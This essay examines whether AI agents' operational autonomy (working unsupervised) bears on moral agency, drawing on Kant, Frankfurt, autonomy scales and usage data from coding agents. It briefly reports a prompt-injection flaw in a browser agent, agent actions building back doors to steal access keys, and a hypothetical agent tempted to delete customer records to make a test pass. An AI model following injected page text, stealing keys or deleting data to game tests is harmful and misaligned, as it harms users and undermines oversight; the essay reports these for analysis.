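# Operational autonomy and self-governance in AI agents: does acting unsupervised bear on moral agency?

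## Two meanings of autonomy, and what moral agency asks for

Autonomy has two meanings in discussions of AI agents, which are systems built on one or more AI models that use tools to act in an environment. In engineering and in governance frameworks, it is the degree to which a system acts without human intervention. In moral philosophy, it is self-governance, which means directing one's conduct by reasons or principles one holds as one's own. AI agents now have a good deal of autonomy in the engineering sense. Philosophers disagree about whether this bears on moral agency, which is roughly the capacity to let moral requirements guide one's conduct.

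Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that sends out invoices, switches on auto-approve (a setting that lets the agent act without asking permission for each action) and leaves for an hour. The agent reads the code, changes several files, runs the tests, undoes a change that made things worse and tries another. It also comes across a folder of customer records. Deleting the folder would make a failing test pass, but the agent leaves it alone, repairs the fault another way and writes a summary. An engineer can tell from the log alone that the agent was autonomous during that hour, since nobody intervened. Before calling it autonomous, a moral philosopher would want to know why it left the records alone, and the log may well not show that.

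### Running without an operator

In robotics, an autonomous machine is one that operates for a long time without a human operator. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, compare a self-driving vehicle, which can find its way along different routes, with a remote-controlled car, which stops when the person holding the controller stops. The vehicle counts as autonomous because it does not need human input in real time, even though its designers' earlier decisions shape what it does. The robotics website Robotics Through Science Fiction traces this usage to the fly-ball governor, a spinning device that regulated unattended steam engines.

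In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) define operational autonomy as the degree of "human operator disinvolvement" while the robot runs. A robot vacuum cleaner has a lot of it, and a telepresence robot has almost none because a person steers every movement. Of the 500 research papers on human-robot interaction they reviewed, 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy, and 178 used the operational one. Another 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", without defining it.

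The definition looks at what the human is doing. A drone swarm does a great deal for itself, yet it typically scores low on operational autonomy because its operator stays heavily involved. Kim and colleagues therefore put the robot's own goal-directed contribution on a separate axis. Operational autonomy also comes in degrees, and engineers have tried to put numbers on them. In the definition that *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* offers for control engineering, a system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, if it can achieve those goals by itself without external intervention. Its level of autonomy *L* is then a product:

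*L* = (measure of the set of goals) × (measure of the set of uncertainties)

A coding agent that copes with missing documentation and broken tools would have a higher *L* than one that succeeds only in a tidy project. The formula takes the goals as given, so *L* is the same whoever chose them. Current scales for AI agents measure something related, and one has five levels, defined by the role left to the user. European law also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The AI Act's definition, which *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* quotes, covers systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy".

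Some engineering definitions of autonomy cover more than acting unsupervised. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) separates weak autonomy, the ability to choose means to goals that someone else has set, from strong autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals and values. The engineering and philosophical meanings therefore overlap somewhat, and writers sometimes shift from one to the other. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) begins with self-government, mentions the philosophers' idea of deciding one's own goals, and then infers with a "hence" that autonomy in AI involves the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. That does not follow, because a thermostat also runs without real-time intervention and does not decide its own goals.

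Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) think such slips do damage, because a word that merely describes a machine's operation then carries the normative weight that "autonomy" has in human life. Spiegel (2024), however, concludes in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that the boundary between autonomy and mere automatism is fluid, because learning algorithms run quite independently of their programmers and users, far more so than a coffee machine does.

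### Governing oneself

For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on. The test of such a law is whether one could will it as a law for every rational being. Heteronomy is the opposite condition, in which the will takes its direction from something other than its own reason. Kant's illustration is lying. A person may avoid lies in order to keep a good reputation, and for that person the rule lapses as soon as reputation stops mattering. Someone who rejects lying because it could not be a universal law stays bound whatever they happen to want. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes a similar point with taxes, in an example that *About the Groundwork* recounts: one person pays to escape a penalty, another because paying is right, and the tax office receives the same sum from both. (Scholars disagree about whether Kant's text bears out her reading.)

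For Kant, a will is heteronomous not only when it obeys another person's command but also when it simply follows its own strongest inclination. A castaway with no one to obey could therefore still be heteronomous. Likewise, the absence of an operator is not enough to make an agent autonomous in Kant's sense. In the coding example, assuming the agent has a will at all, Kant would ask what principle kept the customer records safe and why the agent followed it.

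Most recent work addresses a broader kind of autonomy. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), distinguishes moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, from personal autonomy, which a person can show in any part of life, such as a career or a marriage. The most influential model of personal autonomy comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 work on free will. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that later writers absorbed this work into the theory of autonomy.

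Frankfurt's account is hierarchical. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. A smoker on her first day of quitting has two first-order desires, to smoke and to abstain. She also wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves her, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. If she smokes, nobody has forced her, and in a sense she does what she wants, but she acts on a desire she did not want to act on. If she abstains, her will is the one she wants to have. A second smoker might have the same two first-order desires but not care which of them wins. Frankfurt calls such a creature a wanton. A wanton may reason very well about where to buy cigarettes, but she has no concern about which desires to act on.

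*Frankfurt's Theory*, an online introduction, distinguishes a person's freedom of action, which is roughly action without physical restraint or coercion, from freedom of the will. The two meanings of autonomy differ in a similar way. An unattended coding agent has something like freedom of action. Whether it has anything like freedom of the will depends on whether it has the right internal organisation, which an hour without supervision does not give it.

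Frankfurt's critics raise two objections. The first concerns what it means to identify with a desire. If it means acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, it excludes many traits for which people are plainly responsible, since few of us approve of everything we are. The second objection is that the account leads to a regress. If a first-order desire counts as one's own only when a higher-order desire endorses it, the higher-order desire would seem to need endorsement too. Some philosophers respond by adding conditions on how the reflection came about. History-sensitive accounts, for example, consider how a person acquired her values. Others drop the hierarchy and treat autonomy as a general capacity to respond to reasons.

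Frankfurt's theory is also procedural, because it makes autonomy depend on how a person relates to her motives and leaves their content open. Substantive theories add a requirement about what the person values or the circumstances in which she lives. The standard test case is Marina Oshana's "angel of the house", which *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) discusses at length. A woman chooses a subservient marriage, has thought about the values behind the choice and finds the life wholly gratifying. She has no say over money or major family decisions and has none of the skills she would need to change her situation. A procedural theorist has little ground for denying that she is autonomous. Oshana denies it, because others hold the actual power over how her life goes. Christman observes that this verdict gives up neutrality, since theorists may end up calling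 people autonomous only when they find their ways of life acceptable.

The choice between these theories would matter a good deal for AI agents. On a view like Oshana's, an agent that its operator can halt or retrain at will would presumably not be self-governing, however well it reflected. Working unsupervised for an hour would not change that, because the operator would still have that power.

Many current theories divide the requirements for personal autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions cover the abilities to think rationally, control oneself, form intentions and act on them, and reflect critically on one's values. Authenticity conditions require that the values be the person's own. Christman's version of authenticity, as Rubel and colleagues describe it, requires that a person would not feel alienated from her basic commitments if she reflected on them over a sustained period,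 in a range of conditions, and considering how she came by them. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) use a thinner notion, on which behaviour is authentic if it relates back to what that individual system has experienced and learned. They choose it because it does not presuppose consciousness, which they think Kantian self-governance does.

Christman distinguishes basic autonomy, a minimal status that most adults must have on any plausible theory, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves. Philosophers connect basic autonomy with responsibility, so it is also the fair standard for a machine. Few people have examined all their values, so it would prove little if an AI agent had not either.

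### What a moral agent is

Formosa and colleagues, following the philosopher Kenneth Himma, describe moral agents as those whose behaviour can and ought to be guided by moral requirements, and whom others can hold responsible for meeting them. On what they call the standard view, two capacities are each necessary and together sufficient for moral agency. The first is the capacity to deliberate rationally in a way that leads to free decisions. The second is the capacity to understand moral concepts well enough to recognise when a requirement applies. On this view, both capacities depend on consciousness, which is one of the more contested points in the debate about machines.

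Moral agency is much narrower than agency. A bacterium that moves toward nutrients acts in a goal-directed way, which is enough to make it an agent on some accounts. For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, an agent is a system that things can be "up to". Whether a cat pushes a glass off the table is up to the cat, but whether it sheds hair is not. Still, nobody thinks the cat has breached a duty, and the same is true of a bear that steals campers' food, an example from Formosa and colleagues. Computer scientists use "agent" even more loosely, for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. The term "AI agent" comes from that usage, so it implies nothing about morality.

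Being a moral agent is also different from being a moral patient, which is something to which others owe moral concern. A bear cannot do wrong, but torturing it for fun would wrong it. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* records that autonomy appears in arguments about robot rights, but those arguments concern what people owe to machines.

Legal liability is a separate question from moral agency. Companies pay damages without anyone first establishing that they have a conscience, and a legislature could make an AI agent liable by statute without settling whether it is a moral agent. If the coding agent had deleted the customer records, a court could have ordered someone to pay without deciding that question. *Robot as Legal Person* criticises proponents of electronic personhood for basing it on "autonomous" behaviour without defining autonomy, and for confusing autonomy with unpredictability,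 which machines under direct human control can also show.

Theories of moral agency have traditionally required autonomy in the sense of self-governance. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) state that the engineering conception is not relevant to attributing moral responsibility, which typically requires something like a capacity to choose one's goals and act freely. The main reason is that blaming someone for an act means treating it as the result of that person's own judgement, and if the judgement was somebody else's, the blame tends to move to them. The automated car in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* fits this pattern, because the passenger, the designers and the lawmakers choose the trip to the grocery store and the car's safety priorities.

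A second reason is that morality can require an agent to give up a goal, and only an agent that can review its goals can give one up because morality requires it. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who takes over his father's values, becomes a mercenary, begins to have doubts and ends as a peace activist. The story is easy to believe of a man, but they leave open whether it is even imaginable of a robot. Kantians give a third, more radical reason. They hold that moral obligation arises from the capacity to impose law on oneself, so a being without that capacity would have no obligations.

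Moral agency may involve more than self-governance. Hakli and Mäkelä list autonomy as one of six groups of capacities that philosophers have proposed, alongside intentionality, rationality, sentience, normative understanding and sociality. These theories were developed around adult humans, in whom the two kinds of autonomy usually go together but can separate. As Rubel and colleagues note, a hostage keeps the capacity for self-government with almost no room to act on it. A night guard may work alone for years without asking whether the orders make sense.

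### Three forms of the question

The claim that operational autonomy bears on moral agency can mean at least three things. One is that autonomy is *sufficient*, so any system with enough of it is a moral agent. A single clear counterexample would refute this, and the vacuum cleaner and the fly-ball governor are obvious candidates. Anyone who defends the claim has to say what degree or kind of independence these devices lack.

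Acting unsupervised might instead be *necessary* for moral agency. An agent whose user approves every command could then not be a moral agent, however it reasoned. A junior doctor whose prescriptions all need a senior's signature seems to be a counterexample, but a defender of the claim can reply that moral agency requires only the ability to act unsupervised, which the doctor has even without the opportunity.

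Or it might be *evidence*. Write *O* for a high degree of operational autonomy and *M* for moral agency. Then *O* is evidence for *M* just in case

*P*(*O* | *M*) > *P*(*O* | not *M*),

that is, if moral agents are likelier than other systems to run unattended for long. How strong the evidence is depends on how often systems without moral agency manage the same thing. It depends too on whether the abilities that keep an agent going for an hour, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes, overlap with those that moral agency requires. Someone can consistently reject sufficiency and necessity and still accept that the hour counts for something.

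## What autonomy scales measure in coding and browsing agents

Unsupervised work can count as evidence only if we know how unsupervised it was. Some researchers grade an AI agent by the role its user plays, others propose testing how much help it needs, and AI companies count minutes and approvals in their own usage data. The results can differ for the same agent, because an agent may be allowed independence without using it well.

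### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. So an agent that needs approval for every step from the AI agent that made the request has little autonomy by this definition, even when no human is watching.

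The scale has five levels, one for each role the user can play. Feng and colleagues illustrate the differences by placing the same agent at each level, asking it each time for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has a model that can operate a computer through the graphical interface, and tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents.

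At L1 the user is an *operator*. She plans the research and does most of it, and the agent helps when she calls on it. It suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarises a report if she clicks a button, and proposes completions when she starts writing code to analyse a dataset. It carries out a suggestion only after she accepts it.

At L2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. She gives the agent the reading and summarising and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells her and she decides to skip it. She can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

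An L3 agent does the planning and the work itself, and the user becomes a *consultant*. The agent asks her which parts of the literature to examine more closely and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over its work or edit its output directly.

At L4 the user is an *approver*. The agent shows her its plan only for transparency, and turns to her when it is blocked or needs her consent for an action. She supplies a password or a key to an analysis tool, and at the end confirms the report's format. An L3 agent might have asked what she wanted from the report, but the L4 agent has already chosen bullet points and asks her only to approve them.

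At L5, the user is an *observer*. The agent finds the literature, downloads data, runs the analysis and polishes the report on its own, working around obstacles as it goes. The user can only read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, partly because small errors compound over many steps when nobody corrects them.

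Since the model, the tools and the request never change, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. This bears on moral agency. On any theory that locates moral agency in an agent's internal capacities, the L5 version of the research agent has no better claim to it than the L1 version, because both run on the same model and they differ only in when they hand control to the user. (A developer could also raise an agent's level by training the model to ask fewer questions, and that would change something internal.)

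Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they treat as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency because it can do so little, but it has a lot of autonomy if it processes figures in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

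Feng and colleagues use "intention" broadly to mean whatever prompts an action, and they acknowledge in a note that some people deny machines can have true intentions. This broad usage is reasonable for interface design, but it means that an agent's grade on their scale doesn't show whether the agent has real intentions, which many theories of moral agency require.

### Independence allowed and independence shown

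Developers know what permissions they have built into an agent, but an outsider needs a test to check its autonomy level. Ordinary benchmarks record whether an agent completed a task, but not how much user involvement it needed. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which a user stands by to help. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a threshold *T*, it is an L5 agent. If not, the user starts to help as an L4 user would, by approving and rejecting actions, and the agent tries again. The user does more in each round until the agent reaches *T*, and keeps a log that the evaluators then use to determine the agent's level.

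Suppose that *T* is 80% and that a coding agent gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| Round | User's part | Success rate | Reaches 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (L5) | 55% | No |
| 2 | Approves or rejects actions (L4) | 72% | No |
| 3 | Also gives advice and preferences (L3) | 85% | Yes |

The agent is L3 because consultation is the least involvement with which it succeeds often enough. If *s*(*k*) is its success rate with the involvement typical of level *k*, its level is the largest *k* for which *s*(*k*) ≥ *T*, where *T* is the required success rate.

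The agent's level depends heavily on the choice of *T*. It would be L4 with *T* at 70% and L5 with *T* at 50%. A better model might also raise its unaided score from 55% to 81%, moving it from L3 to L5 even if its developers hadn't changed when it consults people. So the result of Feng and colleagues' test depends partly on capability, which they kept out of their definition.

The test measures demonstrated independence, which is how little help an agent needs to do well. Permitted independence is how much its developers and users let it do without them. In the invoice example, the developer who switched on auto-approve and left for an hour permitted the agent something close to L5. If that agent has the scores in the table, it has demonstrated only L3, and it will fail at nearly half of such tasks when nobody is there to advise it. Conversely, a bank might insist on approving every command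 from an agent that would pass the test without help.

The distinction complicates the use Feng and colleagues propose for their scale. They want an outside body to issue *autonomy certificates* stating the maximum level at which an agent can operate. To get one, a developer would have to show that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. But an agent that needs help may not ask for it, so an L3 certificate would need evidence that the agent stops to look for a user. The agent in the table did badly alone, and its 55% doesn't show whether it stopped or carried on and made mistakes.

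Permitted independence is easier to determine from the software. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues inspect an agent's orchestration code, the program that runs the AI model as part of a larger system. They score the code for the impact the agent can have and the oversight people keep over it. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a cheap first check that avoids the risks of running the agent, but object that it misses interactions between the agent and its user.

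### Thirty products graded on paper

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five-level scale to 30 prominent products. It rated chat assistants at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. It rated enterprise agents, which automate business tasks such as sales and support, at L1 to L2 during design and often at L3 to L5 once deployed.

The differences come mostly from how the products take turns with people. In their ordinary chat form, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and wait for the next message. Browser agents tend to keep going, and two of the five in the Index, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use, gave users no way to get involved between the request and the result. With an enterprise agent, a person first sets up triggers, actions and limits on a visual canvas. After that, an incoming email or a database change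 can start the agent with no human involved. Command-line coding agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, whereas most browser agents stopped only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

One product can span several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4, and its chat window also handles ordinary questions at L1, so users may not anticipate when a request will trigger actions with real consequences. Staufer and colleagues included a product in the Index only if it met a criterion, roughly equivalent to L2, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's graded scale. The L1 grades therefore apply to the simpler modes of products that can do more.

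Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and did not test how the agents behave. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The grades therefore describe how much independence each product allows, based largely on what its developer says. A product that performs badly can still be graded L5 because its developer left out the controls.

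Comet, graded L4 to L5, shows that a high grade may have little to do with self-direction. In 2025 security researchers found that it was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent follows text on a malicious web page as if it were a command. A stranger then controls the agent instead of its user, which Kant would call heteronomy if the agent had a will. The agent's grade stays the same because the scale accounts only for the user.

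### Who stops a coding agent, and when

Documents show which controls exist but not how people use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers could follow whole sessions. In the public interface through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude models, they could see only individual actions, not the sequences these belonged to. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the interactions themselves, so they used Claude to classify them.

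They measured turns in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. An uninterrupted hour of work, as in the invoice example, would have been very rare.

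The rise was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the tool more, or given it more ambitious work. Turn duration is an awkward measure because a faster model does the same job in a shorter turn. It also differs from the figures in task-length benchmarks, which give the time a task would take a human and so measure difficulty, not supervision.

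Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each action in advance and instead watch for problems. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction. If Anthropic is right, the auto-approve rate on its own overstates how unsupervised these agents are, because a developer can turn off the approval prompts and still watch the agent work.

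Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a large sample of these stops, it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify vague or incomplete requests in 13%, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, but concedes that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features may prompt some of them.

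All these stops count against operational autonomy, because each one ends a turn and an agent that consults its user sits lower on the five-level scale. But in a person, knowing when to ask often shows good judgement, and Anthropic notes in a footnote that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency too. If the agent in the invoice example had paused at the customer records to ask whether anyone still needed them, most of us would have thought better of it, even though it would have scored lower for autonomy.

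### Usage since early 2026

Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured decisions instead of minutes. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt led to around ten actions, and occasionally more than 100.

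This measure comes closer to the philosophers' concerns than measuring time does, because it roughly separates choosing what to do from choosing how. The pattern looks like Yamada's weak autonomy, in which the goals come from someone else. The 30% of planning decisions that fell to Claude may also be weak autonomy, since an agent can pick an approach or decide that a job is finished while still serving the user's goal. The amount of independent work also varied with the user's expertise. A prompt from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions and a prompt from a novice to about five, but an agent's capacity to govern itself is unlikely to more than double when the user changes.

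*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. The measure adds up the hours of agents working in parallel, so this equals roughly three agents running around the clock. Use outside the company was much lower, and about two-thirds of outside users never ran two agents at once during the week measured.

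This kind of runtime does not measure how long an agent works unsupervised. Johnston and colleagues count the time an agent is active and leave out gaps of more than 30 minutes, when it is often waiting for its user. They do not record whether anyone was watching, although nobody can follow several agents closely at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated how long the work would take a person, which does not show how closely the user supervised the agent.

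The largest recent change in how independently agents are allowed to act came in August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running commands or modifying files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and interrupts only if the action looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason for the change that users were approving 97% of permission prompts.

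That figure suggests that some users who look like approvers are closer to observers, a danger Feng and colleagues had raised when they asked how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". The figure does not prove inattention, because most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would also have approved. When the maker changed the default that month, many agents became more autonomous, and later statistics became harder to interpret. Auto-approval used to show that a user had chosen to trust the agent, but now it may show only that the user never opened the settings.

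Users may not know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes work by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their role in the interaction, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A designer may intend the user to approve the agent's actions, but she can do little approving if she doesn't realise that the agent is waiting for her or has already gone ahead.

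### High scores for simple work

Anthropic's February study also had Claude rate the autonomy of almost a million individual actions by customers' agents on a scale from 1 to 10. A low score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. They relied on Claude's general judgement rather than fixed criteria for each point on the scale, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any single score.

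Routine status checks, in which an agent confirms at intervals that a system is still working, had one of the highest average autonomy scores, at 8.0. Cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and sending meeting reminders 7.6, while retrieving patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2. The status checks score high because nobody requests each one, but they demand very little of the agent. A scheduled script of a few lines can do much the same, and nobody considers such a script a moral agent. A high score for this kind of work is therefore hardly evidence of moral agency. A long and difficult repair job might be better evidence, but the score does not distinguish it from a routine check.

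The autonomy score also doesn't reflect how much is morally at stake. Actions that involved building hidden back doors to steal access keys for software services also averaged 8.0 for autonomy. They averaged 6.0 on a separate risk scale, while the status checks averaged 1.1. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests, but this doesn't affect the point about autonomy.

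The researchers do not claim to measure self-governance. Anthropic uses "autonomy" informally for independence from human direction and oversight, and treats it as a feature of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product. Staufer and colleagues say they mean automation without a human in the loop, not "independent volition". Lassiter and Bent use the word for the capacity to operate without external guidance. They list it as one of five dimensions for evaluating agents, alongside interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. None of the five concerns whether an agent endorses its goals.

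Two coding agents could both leave the customer records alone for different reasons. One would have deleted them, but its instructions forbid it to delete anything in that folder. The other leaves them alone because deleting them would harm the customers, and it would have refused even if the developer had told it to go ahead. Both work for an hour without needing approval and finish the repair, so they get the same turn length, autonomy level and score out of 10. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the instructions, or what was at stake for the customers, and see what each agent did.

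## The view that the two are different in kind

Many writers on AI hold that how long an agent works unsupervised has no bearing on whether it is a moral agent. This goes further than saying that autonomy scores miss an agent's reasons. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* warns that operational autonomy "should never be confused with moral or legal agency". It says the main risk comes from the permissions people give to capable systems, not from machines forming intentions of their own.

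### The separation argument

The argument for this view goes as follows.

1. Whether something is a moral agent depends on its own capacities, such as whether it can understand a moral requirement and act on it.
2. Switching on auto-approve raises a coding agent's autonomy level but changes nothing in the model, so the agent's capacities stay as they were.
3. An agent's operational autonomy can therefore rise without any change in its moral agency.
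4. A nurse who needs a colleague's countersignature for everything she does has almost no operational autonomy, yet she is a moral agent. So moral agency does not require operational autonomy.
5. A script that runs unattended has a great deal of operational autonomy and is not a moral agent. So operational autonomy is not enough for moral agency.
6. Neither property brings the other with it, and they cannot be the same property.

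The research agent that Feng and colleagues placed at five levels ran on the same model throughout. Auto-approve is a similar change: the user stops pressing a key before each action, and it would be very strange if that turned the agent into a moral agent. (A product might also tell the model that nobody is watching, and the model might then behave differently. But that changes what the model knows about its situation, much as an employee's situation changes when the boss goes home.)

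We can put this in symbols. Let *c* stand for an agent's capacities and *p* for the permissions that people give it. Moral agency *M* depends on capacities alone, while operational autonomy *O* depends on both:

*M* = *g*(*c*), *O* = *f*(*c*, *p*)

Auto-approve changes *p* and leaves *c* alone, so it can move *O* but not *M*.

The nurse can be a moral agent even if she is unable to work alone. One could reply, as with the junior doctor, that she is able to and merely lacks permission. But suppose she is a trainee who would make dangerous dosing errors if nobody checked her. She can still falsify a chart, comfort a frightened patient or refuse an order she thinks is wrong, and we would blame or praise her for it. She does need to be able to decide for herself what to propose and what to refuse, which is self-governance. So moral agency requires autonomy only if "autonomy" means self-governance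 rather than working unsupervised.

Another reply is that an unattended script is too simple to count as autonomous. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) consider a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. They do not want to call it autonomous because, although nobody intervenes while it runs, its designer fixed every step in advance. They reserve the word for artefacts that determine their course of action at run time, based on conditions in their environment and without human intervention.

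A script can be autonomous by this stricter definition too. Johnson and Verdicchio describe a trading program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on a fixed list of criteria. When two companies tie, one version asks its user which to buy, while another takes the first in alphabetical order or picks at random. The version that doesn't ask is more autonomous, but the difference may be just a line of code that sorts names, which seems unlikely to bring a program any closer to moral agency. Anthropic similarly found high autonomy scores for routine status checks.

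The claim that moral agency depends on an agent's own capacities is more open to dispute. *Agents Without Agency*, which draws on sociology and linguistic anthropology, treats agency as something that emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the setting. On this view supervision might matter, because it affects how people hold one another to account. If a hospital stopped requiring countersignatures, the nurse would answer alone for mistakes she used to share the blame for. She would be responsible for more, but she was already a moral agent. Auto-approve does not even shift responsibility toward the agent. If the customer records disappeared while the developer was out, most people would blame the developer for leaving.

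### Johnson and Noorman on two senses of the word

Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Artefactual agency and artefactual moral agency*, distinguish several ways in which an artefact can be an agent. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* sets out and criticises these distinctions. An artefact may simply affect what happens, as the system that keeps a spacecraft correctly oriented does. It may act for someone, as a trading program does when it replaces a stockbroker. Or it may be autonomous. Johnson and Noorman separate the engineering sense of autonomy from a moral sense, which they define as the capacity to choose freely how to act.

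They ask engineers who use the word to make clear which sense they mean, but they deny that operating independently can ground moral agency. In their view, rules about how something ought to behave make sense only if it can choose freely how to act, and a machine's actions stay tied to the intentions of its designers and users. They compare a traffic light with an officer directing traffic. The two do the same job, but an officer who carelessly waves cars into a crowd has done something wrong, and a faulty light has not. By the same reasoning, a coding agent may do a human programmer's work without being answerable for it as a programmer would be.

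Tollon objects to both senses of "autonomous". The objection to the engineering sense comes from Richard Alterman, who questioned the line between preparing a system and running it. When a run fails, engineers take the system back, fix the fault and run it again, so its intelligence is a joint product of people and machine. Tollon concludes that, in discussions of how people design AI systems, there is no independence from human control that "autonomous" could refer to, so the confusion that worries Johnson does not arise.

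Alterman's point goes too far. Operational autonomy concerns who is involved during a stretch of work, so an hour without intervention counts as autonomous in this sense however often people debugged the agent beforehand. Some writers also do confuse the two senses of autonomy. The point is better taken as a warning that a successful unsupervised hour may be as much to the engineers' credit as to the agent's.

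The objection to the moral sense is more serious. Johnson has written that there is something mysterious and non-deterministic about human decisions, which makes people free and therefore responsible. As Tollon points out, this presupposes libertarianism about free will, the view that determinism would rule out freedom and that people are free because the world is not deterministic. This position is controversial, and anyone who bases the contrast between people and machines on it first has to show that it is true. Tollon prefers a less metaphysical account and mentions several candidates, such as the ability to govern oneself, to act on one's aims, or to act free of coercion and manipulation.

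The separation argument does not require libertarian free will. On Frankfurt's theory, for instance, the trainee nurse can care about which of her desires move her, while the trading program has no desires to care about. But if self-governance is a natural capacity that a deterministic being could have, the fact that engineers designed a machine does not by itself show that it lacks this capacity. Johnson and Noorman could still say that running unsupervised is not self-governance, but they would need a further argument to reserve self-governance for human beings.

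Tollon also gives an example in which an autonomous machine is not responsible for the harm it does. A person programs a drone with the location of a strike, and from take-off the drone does the rest by itself. The people at the location turn out to be civilians, and the fault is human even though the drone acted autonomously. The example supports less than it seems to, because the drone did not choose the target. A drone that chose its own target would be a harder test, and people might well judge it differently.

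### Standards that someone else set

Even if a machine could in principle govern itself, there may be a reason why today's agents do not. Kahl (2026) accepts "agentic" as an engineering label for systems that carry out tasks on their own, but rejects the inference that they are agents in the sense relevant to responsibility. Such systems can optimise very effectively, but they do so under standards set from outside.

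A related article by Kahl gives this a more formal shape. In slightly simplified notation, a system's evaluative structure is

ℰ = (Ω, ℛ)

where Ω is the source of the standards by which the system evaluates things, and ℛ is the set of conditions under which those standards can be revised. Kahl calls a system that adapts to its circumstances but cannot revise its standards a maintenance system, however complex its behaviour.

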